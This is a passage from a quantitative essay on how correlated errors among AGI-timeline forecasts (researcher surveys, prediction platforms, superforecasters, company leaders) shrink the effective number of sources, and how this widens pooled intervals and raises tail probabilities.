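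The average correlation between two experts on the same panel was 0.39, which happens to match the figure for Kohli's nine language models. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges, and a panel of 11 experts is equivalent to 2.2.

Cooke calls the clustering of central estimates moderate, and found much less dependence in whether the experts' 90% ranges contained the true value. Some experts give wider ranges than others, so one range may contain a value that another misses even when both central estimates are too low. These results suggest that AGI forecasters could share an error in their medians but differ in how well their ranges allow for it. Cooke also found that agreement within a panel did not predict its performance.

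Broomell and Budescu developed a model of where such correlations come from. It uses five factors to predict how strongly two judges' opinions will correlate. Two describe the evidence: the number of cues, or pieces of evidence, and how strongly the cues correlate with one another. The other three describe how the judges distinguish between cues, how they weigh them and how consistently they apply those weights. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between cues was central, and they tested the model's predictions on real data.

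A simple case shows why the cues matter so much. Suppose two forecasters each average five benchmarks, with none in common, and any two of the ten benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each benchmark and keeps what they all reflect. The correlation between the two forecasters' averages is

5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.68.

Forecasters who read different evidence are therefore less independent than they seem if all the evidence reflects the same underlying progress. Their errors may be more or less strongly correlated than their opinions. Broomell and Budescu also found that adding judges typically helps more than adding cues, so a small panel can still be worth enlarging even if its members are correlated.

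Economists have the longest forecasting records, but even these leave ρ uncertain. Clemen and Winkler estimated the correlations between four econometric models' errors from only 20 quarters of errors. With 20 independent observations, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.87. Forecasts made four quarters ahead overlap, so the same recession can spoil four in a row, and 20 quarters of them amount to only about five independent observations. With five observations, the interval would widen to between −0.48 and 0.98.

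The plain average's success in that test does not show how large the correlations were, because poor estimates can spoil the "optimal" weights at almost any level of correlation. The test is better evidence that little can be established from 20 quarters of data than it is of the value of ρ.

### From individual experts to source families

Cooke's 0.39 correlation applies to two people on the same panel. An AGI pool combines whole families, and the correlation between two families' averages can be much higher than the correlation between their members.

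Let w be the error correlation between two members of the same family, and b the correlation between members of different families. Averaging a large family removes its members' private errors and leaves a variance of wσ². The covariance between two families' averages is bσ². Dividing one by the other gives

ρ between families = b / w.

So ρ is the fraction of a family's common error that the other families share. If w is 0.39, as on Cooke's panels, these are the values of b that different levels of ρ require:

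| ρ between families | Correlation between members of different families |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.27 between a survey respondent and a superforecaster would be weaker than that between two experts on a typical panel, but it is enough to give their families a ρ of 0.7. Small families are less correlated because averaging only a few forecasts leaves some private error. If b is 0.20, the average of five company leaders has a correlation of 0.45 with a large family, while two large families have a correlation of 0.51.

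### How far the evidence carries over to AGI

Most of the questions above resolved within three years, while the AGI medians run from the late 2020s to 2050. A longer wait leaves more time for events no forecaster can foresee, which raises ρ, but also more room for people to disagree about how the world works, which lowers it. Two forecasters with the same view of next year's benchmarks can differ by decades on AGI if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

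Short-term results are also a weak guide to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Underestimating AI scores on FrontierMath is therefore only modest evidence that a group's AGI date is too late.

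A correlation measured across hundreds of questions also describes an average, but AGI will arrive at most once. For a single event, ρ is only a judgement of how much of their possible error the families share. The values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 cover most of the plausible range for ρ between families.

The best-supported value is 0.5, although the support is indirect. It requires a correlation of about 0.2 between members of different families, half of what Cooke measured within panels. A correlation of that size seems reasonable for people who have different training but follow the same news. The three groups that forecast FrontierMath give a similar value, 0.53, but that estimate is too unstable to add much support.

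The case for 0.2 is much weaker. It would mean that four fifths of researchers' shared error is specific to researchers. The mathematics question is evidence against this, since the survey respondents, the LEAP experts, the superforecasters and the public all expected it to take far longer than it did. In the earlier illustration, the possibility of one technical obstacle was enough to put ρ at 0.3. The main arguments for a value as low as 0.2 are that the families define AGI differently and that company leaders see evidence nobody else has. A value of 0.2 is best treated as the most favourable case for pooling.

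The record of forecasts about AI fits an error correlation (ρ) of 0.7 better than 0.2. Even 0.7 may be too low for some pairs of sources. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answer the same questions in the same weeks, and Murphy and colleagues found that their forecasts largely agree. But 0.7 may be too high for other pairs, since the bullish survey group avoided most of the benchmark misses and the company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Raising ρ above 0.7 would make little difference to a pool, because four sources are equivalent to 1.29 independent ones when ρ is 0.7 and to 1.08 when it is 0.9.

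## Estimating the effective number for a real set of AGI forecasts

Anyone who collects AGI forecasts soon has several from the same kind of source, such as two surveys by one project or interviews with three company heads. Two surveys of AI researchers probably share more of their error than a survey and a company head's forecast do, so a single correlation can't describe every pair of forecasts.

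### Two correlations instead of one

Let ρ_w be the error correlation between two sources in the same family, and ρ_b the correlation between two sources in different families. Suppose there are k families with m sources each, or km sources in all. Each source has a correlation of 1 with itself, ρ_w with its m − 1 relatives and ρ_b with the (k − 1)m sources outside its family. These add up to

1 + (m−1)ρ_w + (k−1)m·ρ_b.

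If the sources were independent, the sum would be 1 and a plain average would have a variance of σ²/km. Correlation multiplies that variance by the sum, so the effective number of sources is

n_eff = km / [1 + (m−1)ρ_w + (k−1)m·ρ_b].

When ρ_w and ρ_b are equal, this becomes the earlier formula with one correlation.

Statisticians use the same expression to plan trials in schools, where pupils in the same classroom tend to be more alike than pupils in different classrooms. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives it as the factor by which such a trial must increase its sample size. Here, the forecasts correspond to pupils and the families to classrooms.

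Rearranging the formula shows what each kind of addition to the list can achieve:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ_b + (ρ_w − ρ_b)/k + (1 − ρ_w)/(km)].

The three terms are the error that all sources share, the error shared only within a family, and the error private to each source. More sources from families already in the pool reduce only the private term. Sources from new families also reduce the family term, but neither reduces the term shared by all sources, ρ_b.

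### Twelve sources, three cases

A reviewer in 2026 could plausibly end up with these twelve sources:

- **Researcher surveys and expert panels:** the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024, and the LEAP experts' forecast of spring 2026
- **Forecasting platforms:** the Metaculus AGI question, Manifold's copy of it, and Manifold's "AGI When?"
- **Superforecaster panels:** the 2022 tournament, Samotsvety's 2023 forecast, and the LEAP superforecasters' forecast of spring 2026
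- **Company leaders:** the dates given by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk

The similarities within families are easy to see. The two surveys have the same organiser and recruit similar people. Two of the three platform questions have the same wording, and the third is on the same site as one of those two. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two of the three superforecaster panels.

The low, central and high cases below use the range of ρ_b from the previous section. The values of ρ_w are guesses, constrained mainly by the assumption that related forecasts resemble each other more than they resemble unrelated ones.

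| Case | ρ_w | ρ_b | n_eff, twelve sources | n_eff, one source per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Central | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.6 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.29 |

In the central case, each source's correlations with all twelve sources, itself included, add up to 1 + 1.6 + 4.5 = 7.1, so the effective number is 12 / 7.1 = 1.69. Tripling the list from four sources to twelve raises the effective number by 20% in the low case, 6% in the central case and 2% in the high case. Adding more sources from the same four families without limit would raise the central figure only to 1.74.

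Real lists don't fit the formula exactly, but this changes the result surprisingly little. A correlation of 0.8 is probably too high for the company leaders, because each forecast comes from one person and no averaging has reduced that person's individual error. Lowering their correlation to 0.5 raises the central figure to 1.73. The LEAP experts and LEAP superforecasters probably resemble each other more than most pairs from different families do, and giving them a correlation of 0.9 lowers the central figure to 1.67. The formula also treats all twelve sources as equally precise, which they are not, so it is better for comparing lists than for measuring any one list exactly.

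AI judges are an example of sources whose errors correlate both within and between groups. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of language model and prompt, to check labels for online shopping data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new model family.

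Families of unequal size are a bigger problem. If the twelve sources were nine surveys, one platform, one superforecaster panel and one company leader, a plain average of all twelve would be equivalent to 1.45 independent sources under the central correlations. An average of just four sources, one per family, would be equivalent to 1.6. The eight extra surveys lower the effective number because they give researchers three quarters of the weight.

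The remedy is to average within each family first and then across families, which raises the figure to 1.63. This fits the advice in *ℓ2-Relaxation* (2020) that when sources fall into equally correlated groups, weights should be equal within each group but can differ between groups. Dropping sources also works. Elliott and Liao (2025) find that discarding some forecasts and averaging the rest is the best approach when the best weights would improve greatly on a plain average.

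### What 1,580 respondents are worth

The same reasoning applies within one survey, where the respondents are the sources and ρ is the correlation between two respondents' errors. The 1,580 researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey count as about 10 independent respondents if ρ is 0.1, and as about 2 if it is 0.5.

Recruiting more respondents would barely increase the effective number. The project's smallest survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents and its largest, in 2023, had 2,778. At a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to 9.75 and 9.97 independent respondents.

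Small panels therefore lose less than one might expect. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked only ten superforecasters how much AI might speed up progress. At the correlation Cooke measured within panels, the effective number for those ten would be 87% of that for 1,580.

A large sample does measure the group's view precisely. Suppose the researchers' average forecast is 20 years, each person's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, and ρ is 0.5. Half of the variance is private, with a standard deviation of 0.57, and averaging 1,580 answers reduces this to 0.014. The survey would then measure the group's central forecast with a standard error of about three and a half months. But the shared error still has a standard deviation of 0.57, so an error of one standard deviation would mean that AGI arrives after about 11 or 35 years instead of 20.

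That precision is useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in the questionnaire. Adamczewski reports that respondents to the 2023 survey who were asked for the number of years until HLMI was 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Others, who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, although consistent answers would have given 50%. With only ten people per format, the average probability would have been uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, and a gap of 20 points could easily have been chance. With hundreds in each format, the gap is clearly an effect of the wording. The wording affects everyone who answers in the same format, so adding respondents makes the effect easier to detect but does not remove it or show which format gives the better date.

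Large samples also help researchers check who answered and whether opinions have changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A panel of ten would probably have missed such a small change.

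### The value of a new kind of source

Adding another researcher survey to the twelve sources in the central case leaves the effective number at 1.69. Adding a source from a new family instead, with errors that have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the other twelve, raises it to 1.86.

This still understates the new source's value, because a plain average gives it only a thirteenth of the weight. The best weight is about a third, which raises the effective number to 2.16. Adding more surveys, platforms, superforecasters and company leaders could never raise it above 1.74. Even if the new source had twice the variance of the others, giving it the best weight, about 15%, would raise the effective number to 1.84.

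Wrongly assuming that the new forecast is independent does little harm in this example. If it received a third of the weight but its correlation with the others was actually 0.5, the effective number would be 1.68, almost the same as without it.

Such a source is hard to find. A correlation of 0.2 is about as low as one could hope for, because a war or a ban on training would upset the new source's forecast too. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, because current forecasts draw on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. A historian who estimated AGI's arrival from how long earlier technologies took to mature would have different evidence from someone who follows benchmarks, but would add much less by reading METR's November report and halving their estimate of the time remaining.

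AI systems that make forecasts are another candidate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They are cheap to consult and can answer questions that no prediction market covers. But Alexander also reports that both AI and top human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and according to Todd it seems to have solved one in September. On this evidence, AI forecasters share at least one of the human forecasters' large errors.

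Consulting several different AI forecasters would not necessarily solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point for training did not eliminate the shared errors. The results in *SynthAVE* are more encouraging about new model families, but the correlation between families was still 0.34. A source's name or origin is a poor guide to its independence, and it is better to ask what evidence it uses that the others do not.

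Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, studied people who estimated statistical correlations and found that averaging more experts generally improved accuracy much more than averaging more methods. If the same holds for AGI timelines, averaging the forecasts of three people who each use one model will generally be more accurate than averaging three forecasts that one person makes with different models.

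Whether accuracy or independence matters more depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the best mix of forecasters when some types are more accurate and others have less error in common. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, such as five people consulted by a planner, but the type whose members have the least error in common should dominate a large one, such as a survey of thousands.

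### Which correlation matters most

The values of ρ_w and ρ_b in all three cases are assumptions, since no AGI forecast has an outcome yet. Rutterford and colleagues advise repeating the calculation over a range of values when the correlation is very uncertain. The table does this for the twelve sources.

| | ρ_b = 0.2 | ρ_b = 0.5 | ρ_b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_w = 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.79 | Not applicable |
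| ρ_w = 0.8 | 2.73 | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| ρ_w = 0.9 | 2.61 | 1.64 | 1.32 |

(The empty case would make relatives less alike than outsiders.)

The effective number depends far more on the correlation between families than on the correlation within them, because 54 of the 66 pairs among the twelve sources join different families. Raising ρ_b from 0.2 to 0.7 halves the effective number when ρ_w is 0.8, while raising ρ_w from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers it by only 8% when ρ_b is 0.5. Dependence also matters outside AGI forecasting. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* presents a general model for pooling experts' distributions, in which the result is quite sensitive to how dependent the experts are.

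Uncertainty about ρ_b does not justify treating all twelve sources as independent. Even if the families' errors were uncorrelated, a ρ_w of 0.8 would make the twelve sources equivalent to only 4.6 independent ones.

To estimate ρ_b precisely, researchers would need to score all the families on the same questions with known outcomes. Todd and Epoch AI have begun doing this, and LEAP already asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. Company leaders are harder to include because they mostly choose what to predict and rarely give probabilities.

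Measuring the correlation between two families' errors precisely also takes many questions. A measured correlation of 0.5 over 50 unrelated questions would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.68, which covers most of the range in the table. Narrowing that to about 0.1 either side would take some 200 questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even 200 questions would not be enough if they were all about benchmark scores, because those are too closely related. A better set would include chip supply, regulation, robotics and employment. The study would also have to run for many years, because two years may well pass without a war or a ban that would upset every AGI forecast.

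## How much interval width returns

This example uses four invented sources, one from each family, to show how many years each value of ρ adds to a pooled interval. Each source gives a median of 15 years to AGI from the start of 2027, with a log spread of 0.8, and its errors are as large as that spread implies. Real sources disagree far more, but the medians are identical here so that only correlation can change the width of the pooled interval.

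### From four forecasts to one interval

In the central case, with ρ at 0.5, four such sources are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, as before, so their pooled log spread is 0.8/√1.6, or about 0.632. The 10% and 90% points lie 1.2816 × 0.632 ≈ 0.811 below and above ln 15 ≈ 2.708, at 1.897 and 3.519. Exponentiating these gives 6.7 and 33.7 years.

The pooled forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives between September 2033 and September 2060. The same steps give the other rows of the table. (The widths come from unrounded figures, so some differ by 0.1 from what the rounded endpoints suggest.)

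| Pool | n_eff | Log spread | 80% interval, years | 80% interval, dates | Width, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 4 | 0.40 | 9.0 to 25.0 | December 2035 to January 2052 | 16.1 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.51 | 7.8 to 28.7 | November 2034 to September 2055 | 20.8 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 6.7 to 33.7 | September 2033 to September 2060 | 27.1 |
| ρ = 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.70 | 6.1 to 37.0 | January 2033 to December 2063 | 30.9 |
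| One source alone | 1 | 0.80 | 5.4 to 41.8 | May 2032 to October 2068 | 36.4 |

Treating the sources as independent cuts the interval by about 20 years, to less than half the width of a single source's. If ρ is 0.5, only 9 of those years are a genuine gain from consulting four sources instead of one, and the other 11 come from wrongly assuming that the shared error cancels.

### The share of lost width recovered

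The independent pool and the single source mark the two extremes, so one can express any other pool's width as a position between them:

share recovered = (width − 16.1) / (36.4 − 16.1).

The share of the lost width that returns is about 23% when ρ is 0.2, 54% when it is 0.5 and 73% when it is 0.7. Each figure is close to ρ partly because the lost variance returns in proportion to ρ. The variance of an average of n sources is σ²/n if they are independent, and it rises linearly to σ² as ρ goes from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5, exactly half of the lost variance returns, whatever the number of sources.

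The share of lost variance that returns differs from the share of lost interval width that returns, for two reasons. Taking the square root raises the share, so 58% of the lost log spread returns in the central case. Converting to years lowers it to 54%, because exponentiating stretches wide intervals more than narrow ones. With four sources, the two effects nearly cancel.

The shortcut gets worse for long lists. With a hundred sources, accounting for a correlation of 0.5 would recover 62% of the lost width, but treating the sources as independent would also lose far more width than with a short list. The independent pool has an 80% interval from 13.5 to 16.6 years, while the correct interval runs from 7.2 to 31.1.

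The twelve sources listed in the previous section show the same effect on a realistic scale. If all twelve had this example's median and log spread, the central correlations would give an interval 26.2 years wide, less than a year narrower than with four sources. An analyst who assumed independence would narrow the interval from 16.1 years to 9.0. The extra eight sources hardly improve the forecast, but they make the error from assuming independence much larger.

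Allowing for correlation has had practical benefits in other fields. Gaba describes a test in which a newsvendor must order stock before knowing the demand, losing sales by ordering too little or wasting stock by ordering too much. A method that allowed for the correlation between forecasts gave more cautious estimates of uncertainty than many existing methods, and in some cases raised expected profits by more than 20%. Gaba also cites an average correlation of 0.6 among managers' sales forecasts. That lies between the central and high cases here, although it is a correlation between forecasts, not between errors.

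### Why most of the years return at the late end

The early end of the interval moves from 9.0 years in the independent pool to 6.7 in the central case, and the late end moves from 25.0 to 33.7. The late end accounts for 8.7 of the 11 years of recovered width, or 79%.

Both ends of the interval move by the same amount on the logarithmic scale. In years, this means dividing and multiplying the median by the same factor, which is 1.67 for the independent pool and 2.25 for the central case. Moving from the independent pool to the central case shortens the early wait of 9 years by about a quarter, or a little over 2 years, and lengthens the late wait of 25 years by about a third, or more than 8 years. The late end moves about 3.8 times as far as the early end. This ratio is the product of the two factors, 1.67 × 2.25, so it grows as the intervals widen.

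A change of only a few years at the early end of the interval can still matter. Someone who has to prepare before AGI arrives would lose more than two of their nine years, and even a slight move in the boundary can greatly raise the chance of a very early arrival.

The pooled median stays at 15 years throughout because all four medians are 15 years and the weights sum to one. Changing the correlation can therefore change only the spread. If the medians differed, correlation could also move the pooled median by changing the best weights.

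The widths depend on the median because every endpoint is a multiple of it. If all four sources had given a median of 5 years, which is closer to the revisions of autumn 2026, each width would be a third as large: 5.4 years for the independent pool, 9.0 for the central case and 12.1 for one source. The share recovered would still be 54%. Ignoring correlation therefore narrows the interval by fewer years when forecasters expect AGI soon, but by the same proportion.

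### Sources with narrower or wider intervals

The log spread of 0.8 is roughly that of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts. Other sources have narrower or wider spreads, so the central case is worth repeating with spreads of 0.6 and 1.0.

| Each source's log spread | One source alone | Independent pool | ρ = 0.5 | Width at ρ = 0.5 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.0 to 32.4 years | 10.2 to 22.0 years | 8.2 to 27.5 years | 19.4 years | 56% |
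| 0.8 | 5.4 to 41.8 years | 9.0 to 25.0 years | 6.7 to 33.7 years | 27.1 years | 54% |
| 1.0 | 4.2 to 54.0 years | 7.9 to 28.5 years | 5.4 to 41.3 years | 35.9 years | 52% |

When the spread σ rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the share recovered hardly changes, but the width itself nearly doubles. That rise adds 16.5 years to the interval, whereas going from the low correlation ρ to the high one adds only 10. The choice of σ therefore probably needs more care than the choice of ρ.

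The spreads of real forecasts vary even more. If four sources had medians of 15 years, a correlation of 0.5, and the same log spread as the August 2025 Metaculus forecast (1.45), their pooled interval would run from 3.5 to 65 years.

### When every source is too confident

All of this assumes that each source's log spread, σ, is accurate. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. If the sources' 80% intervals do so less often, σ is too small even before pooling.

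Suppose each source publishes a log spread of 0.8, but the real variance of their errors is twice what that implies, so the real spread is about 1.13. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct pooled log spread is 1.13/√1.6, or 0.89. No choice of correlation can produce that result from the published spreads, because even the most cautious value, ρ = 1, gives a pooled spread of only 0.8.

In this example, exaggerating ρ can hide overconfidence only until the real variance reaches 1.6 times the published one, the same number as n_eff. Beyond that, the pool needs a second correction, multiplying the spread by the factor by which the sources understate it. The correct interval then runs from 4.8 to 47.2 years, or from October 2031 to March 2074. It is wider than the published interval of any source in the pool because the sources understate their spread.

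The next table shows how often the published 80% interval would contain the arrival date if ρ is 0.5 and the sources understate their variance by different amounts.

| Pool | Variance correct | Real variance twice as large | Real variance four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 58% | 43% | 31% |
| Dependence-aware pool (ρ = 0.5) | 80% | 64% | 48% |

Ignoring correlation reduces an interval's coverage about as much as understating the variance by half. Someone who makes both mistakes has an "80%" interval that probably doesn't contain the true value.

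The factors of two and four come from economists' forecasts. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1982 to 2022 to compare forecasters' stated uncertainty about US growth and inflation with their actual errors. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the stated variance, so the stated spreads were too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the forecasters if anything overstated their uncertainty.

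Those estimates are imprecise. The ratio for growth is clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation the margin of error always includes one. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study that found greater overconfidence in 16,559 forecasts from the same survey since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, spreads about two and a half times too small would produce that gap. The two studies need not conflict, since the second combines all the forecasts and the first separates them by horizon. The first also found that the method of turning a forecaster's answers into a distribution makes a big difference, especially at long horizons.

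We don't know whether the pattern continues at horizons of 15 years or more. People who are too sure about growth two years ahead are unlikely to be better calibrated about a technology that doesn't exist yet, although AGI forecasters do publish very wide intervals.

The usual ways of averaging people's intervals reduce overconfidence only a little. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed an experiment in which 33 bank traders and 62 students gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the weight of an empty Boeing 747. The intervals contained the truth 33% of the time on general knowledge questions and 22% of the time on economics and finance questions. Neither averaging the lower and upper bounds across groups of up to 64 people nor taking their medians brought the hit rate close to 90%.

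In a second data set, where students gave 80% intervals, neither method's hit rate exceeded 65%. These results matter for AGI because LEAP appears to build its published quartiles in much the same way, by taking the median of its panelists' answers. If the typical panelist's interval is too narrow, the panel's probably is too.

Park and Budescu had more success with a rule that takes the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds. With eight people, this raised the hit rate of the 80% intervals to 81.5%. The rule relies on disagreement between people, but the four sources here all have the same bounds, so it would return those bounds unchanged, at 5.4 to 41.8 years. That is wider than the dependence-aware pool's interval, but still too narrow if the real variance is twice the published one.

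Statistical models of pooling also treat overconfidence and dependence between experts as separate problems. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has one parameter for an expert's calibration and another for the correlation between experts. The calibration parameter applies even to an expert consulted alone. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, found that the best simple rule for merging intervals depends on both how overconfident the forecasters are and how dependent they are on one another.

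It would be better to fix the intervals before pooling them. Park and Budescu describe experiments in which changing the question improved the intervals. People gave better-calibrated intervals when asked for the low point, high point and midpoint separately than when asked for a single range. MBA students who forecast financial figures one, two and three months ahead, in that order, gave wider three-month intervals than students who went straight to the third month. A survey could ask about 2030 and 2035 before 2050, although nobody knows whether this would widen AGI intervals by the right amount.

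There is little evidence on how well calibrated AI forecasters are. Todd reports that three of five forecasts made for LEAP fell within the stated intervals, and that progress was much faster than forecast in both misses. Three out of five is about right for 50% intervals and would be only mildly disappointing for 80% intervals, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about a quarter of the time if the questions were unrelated. Epoch AI's comparison for 2025 covers median forecasts, some of which were very close. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The close medians show that the forecasts were well centred on those questions, but not whether the intervals around them were the right width.

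The most worrying case is the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report. Their most aggressive model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster should occasionally see a 4% event, and this one may not have happened as described. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the lower part of that range is well below the pace the inference requires.

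The differences between published spreads are a reason to distrust them. Liberty Street Economics found that some economists consistently state more than twice as much uncertainty as others about the same quantity, which could not happen if they all used the correct model of the economy. AGI forecasts differ similarly, with a Metaculus log spread 1.8 times the LEAP experts'. Different definitions of AGI may explain part of this gap. But if the Metaculus spread is closer to correct for both, the LEAP spread is too small by that factor, which is towards the upper end of the range found for economists.

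## How much probability returns to very early and very late dates

An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of a forecast's probability, and some decisions about AGI depend mainly on those tenths. This section reuses the four invented sources from the interval calculations, each with a median of 15 years from the start of 2027 and a log spread of 0.8, to show how correlation changes the chance of a very early or very late arrival. Here "early" means by the end of 2030 (within 4 years), and "late" means after 2066 (more than 40 years).

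### Two tails at each correlation

In the central case (ρ = 0.5), the pooled log spread is 0.632. The natural logarithm of the 4-year early cut-off is 1.386 and that of the 15-year median is 2.708, so the cut-off is 1.322 below the median on the log scale. That is 2.09 standard deviations (1.322 / 0.632), and a bell curve has 1.8% of its area below that point. The same calculation gives the other cells.

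| Pool | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.45% | 2.6% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| ρ = 0.7 | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| One source alone | 4.9% | 11.0% |

Each source puts the chance of an early arrival at about 1 in 20. Pooling all four as if they were independent lowers that chance to 1 in 2,100, while the central case gives 1 in 55. The early tail is therefore about 38 times as large in the central case as in the independent pool, and the late tail is 8.5 times as large, although the interval is only 1.7 times as wide.

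The factor of 38 is so large partly because the independent pool's tail is so small. The central case recovers 37% of the probability that assuming independence removes from the early tail and 52% of what it removes from the late tail, compared with 54% of the lost interval width. Pooling therefore still removes well over half of the early tail that each source published. Whether pooling should remove that much depends on how far one trusts the bell curve at its edges.

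None of these figures estimates the real chance of AGI by 2030. In February 2026 the Metaculus community gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, far more than any row of the table. The percentages carry over to other forecasts if the times are scaled with the medians. If the four medians were 5 years instead of 15, the same percentages would apply to arrival within 16 months and after a little over 13 years.

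### Why the tails shrink so much more than the interval

On the logarithmic scale, the height of a single source's probability curve at the 4-year cut-off is about 26% of its peak. Pooling raises that fraction to the power of the effective number of sources. Four independent sources reduce it to 0.4%, while the central case, with an effective number of 1.6, reduces it to 11%. The log spread shrinks only with the square root of the effective number. The area beyond the cut-off falls slightly faster than the height, because a narrower curve also drops more steeply past that point.

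The gap between the independent pool and the central case widens at more extreme dates. The chance of AGI within 2 years is about 1 in 4 million in the independent pool and 1 in 1,400 in the central case, roughly 3,000 times as much. The gap is smaller in the late tail in this example only because 40 years is a less extreme date, 1.2 standard deviations from a single source's median compared with 1.65 for the early cut-off.

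The 2016 US presidential election shows the same error with a known outcome. On the morning of the vote, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 23.0% chance of winning Pennsylvania, 21.1% in Michigan and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Multiplying these as if the states were independent gives a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three. In *Epic Fail?*, published in *Chance*, Arnold Barnett allowed for the states' tendency to vote together (Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had chosen the same candidate in ten of the previous twelve elections) and got about 1 in 9.

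Trump won all three. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that almost all the swing-state polls had shared one error, overstating Hillary Clinton's support by two to six percent. One election can't prove that 1 in 9 was right, and Barnett points out that it is unfair to judge a forecaster by the states that turned out worst. But the individual state probabilities were quite reasonable, and multiplying them made the result look extremely unlikely.

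### When the correlation is uncertain

One can give the three cases equal weight and average their tail probabilities rather than choose a single value of ρ. For comparison, the last column of the next table shows the tail probability calculated from the average of the three correlations, 0.47.

| Arrival | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | Average of the three tails | Tail at the average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
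| Within 2 years | 0.003% | 0.072% | 0.21% | 0.096% | 0.057% |
| Within 4 years | 0.45% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| After 40 years | 2.6% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |

At 4 years the two methods nearly agree. At 2 years, averaging the tails gives about two thirds more probability than the other method, and nearly three quarters of that average comes from the high-correlation case. The low-correlation case contributes almost nothing, so it can't offset the high one. The probability of very early dates therefore depends much more on how likely a high correlation is than on the best guess at ρ.

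Averaging the tails very slightly lowers the probability of arrival after 40 years, because a tail probability grows at an increasing rate with ρ only when the cut-off is more than √3 (about 1.7) pooled standard deviations from the median. Closer in, its growth slows. At the average ρ, the 40-year mark is 1.6 standard deviations out and the 2-year mark is 3.3. Both methods give exactly the same log spread, 0.62, so comparing spreads alone would not reveal any difference between them.

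The same arithmetic makes an independent pool hard to defend, even for someone who thinks the sources are probably independent. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the four sources are independent and gives the other 10% to a correlation of 0.5. The chance of AGI within 4 years is then 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1.8%, or about 0.23%. That is nearly five times the independent pool's figure, and most of it comes from the correlated case, which the analyst thought unlikely.

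### When a common premise fails

So far ρ has been uncertain, but its value has not changed the pool's centre of 15 years. All four sources could also share a premise that turns out to be false, such as that benchmark gains track progress towards AGI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the median wait would then be 50 years, with a log spread of 0.8, the same as for a single source.

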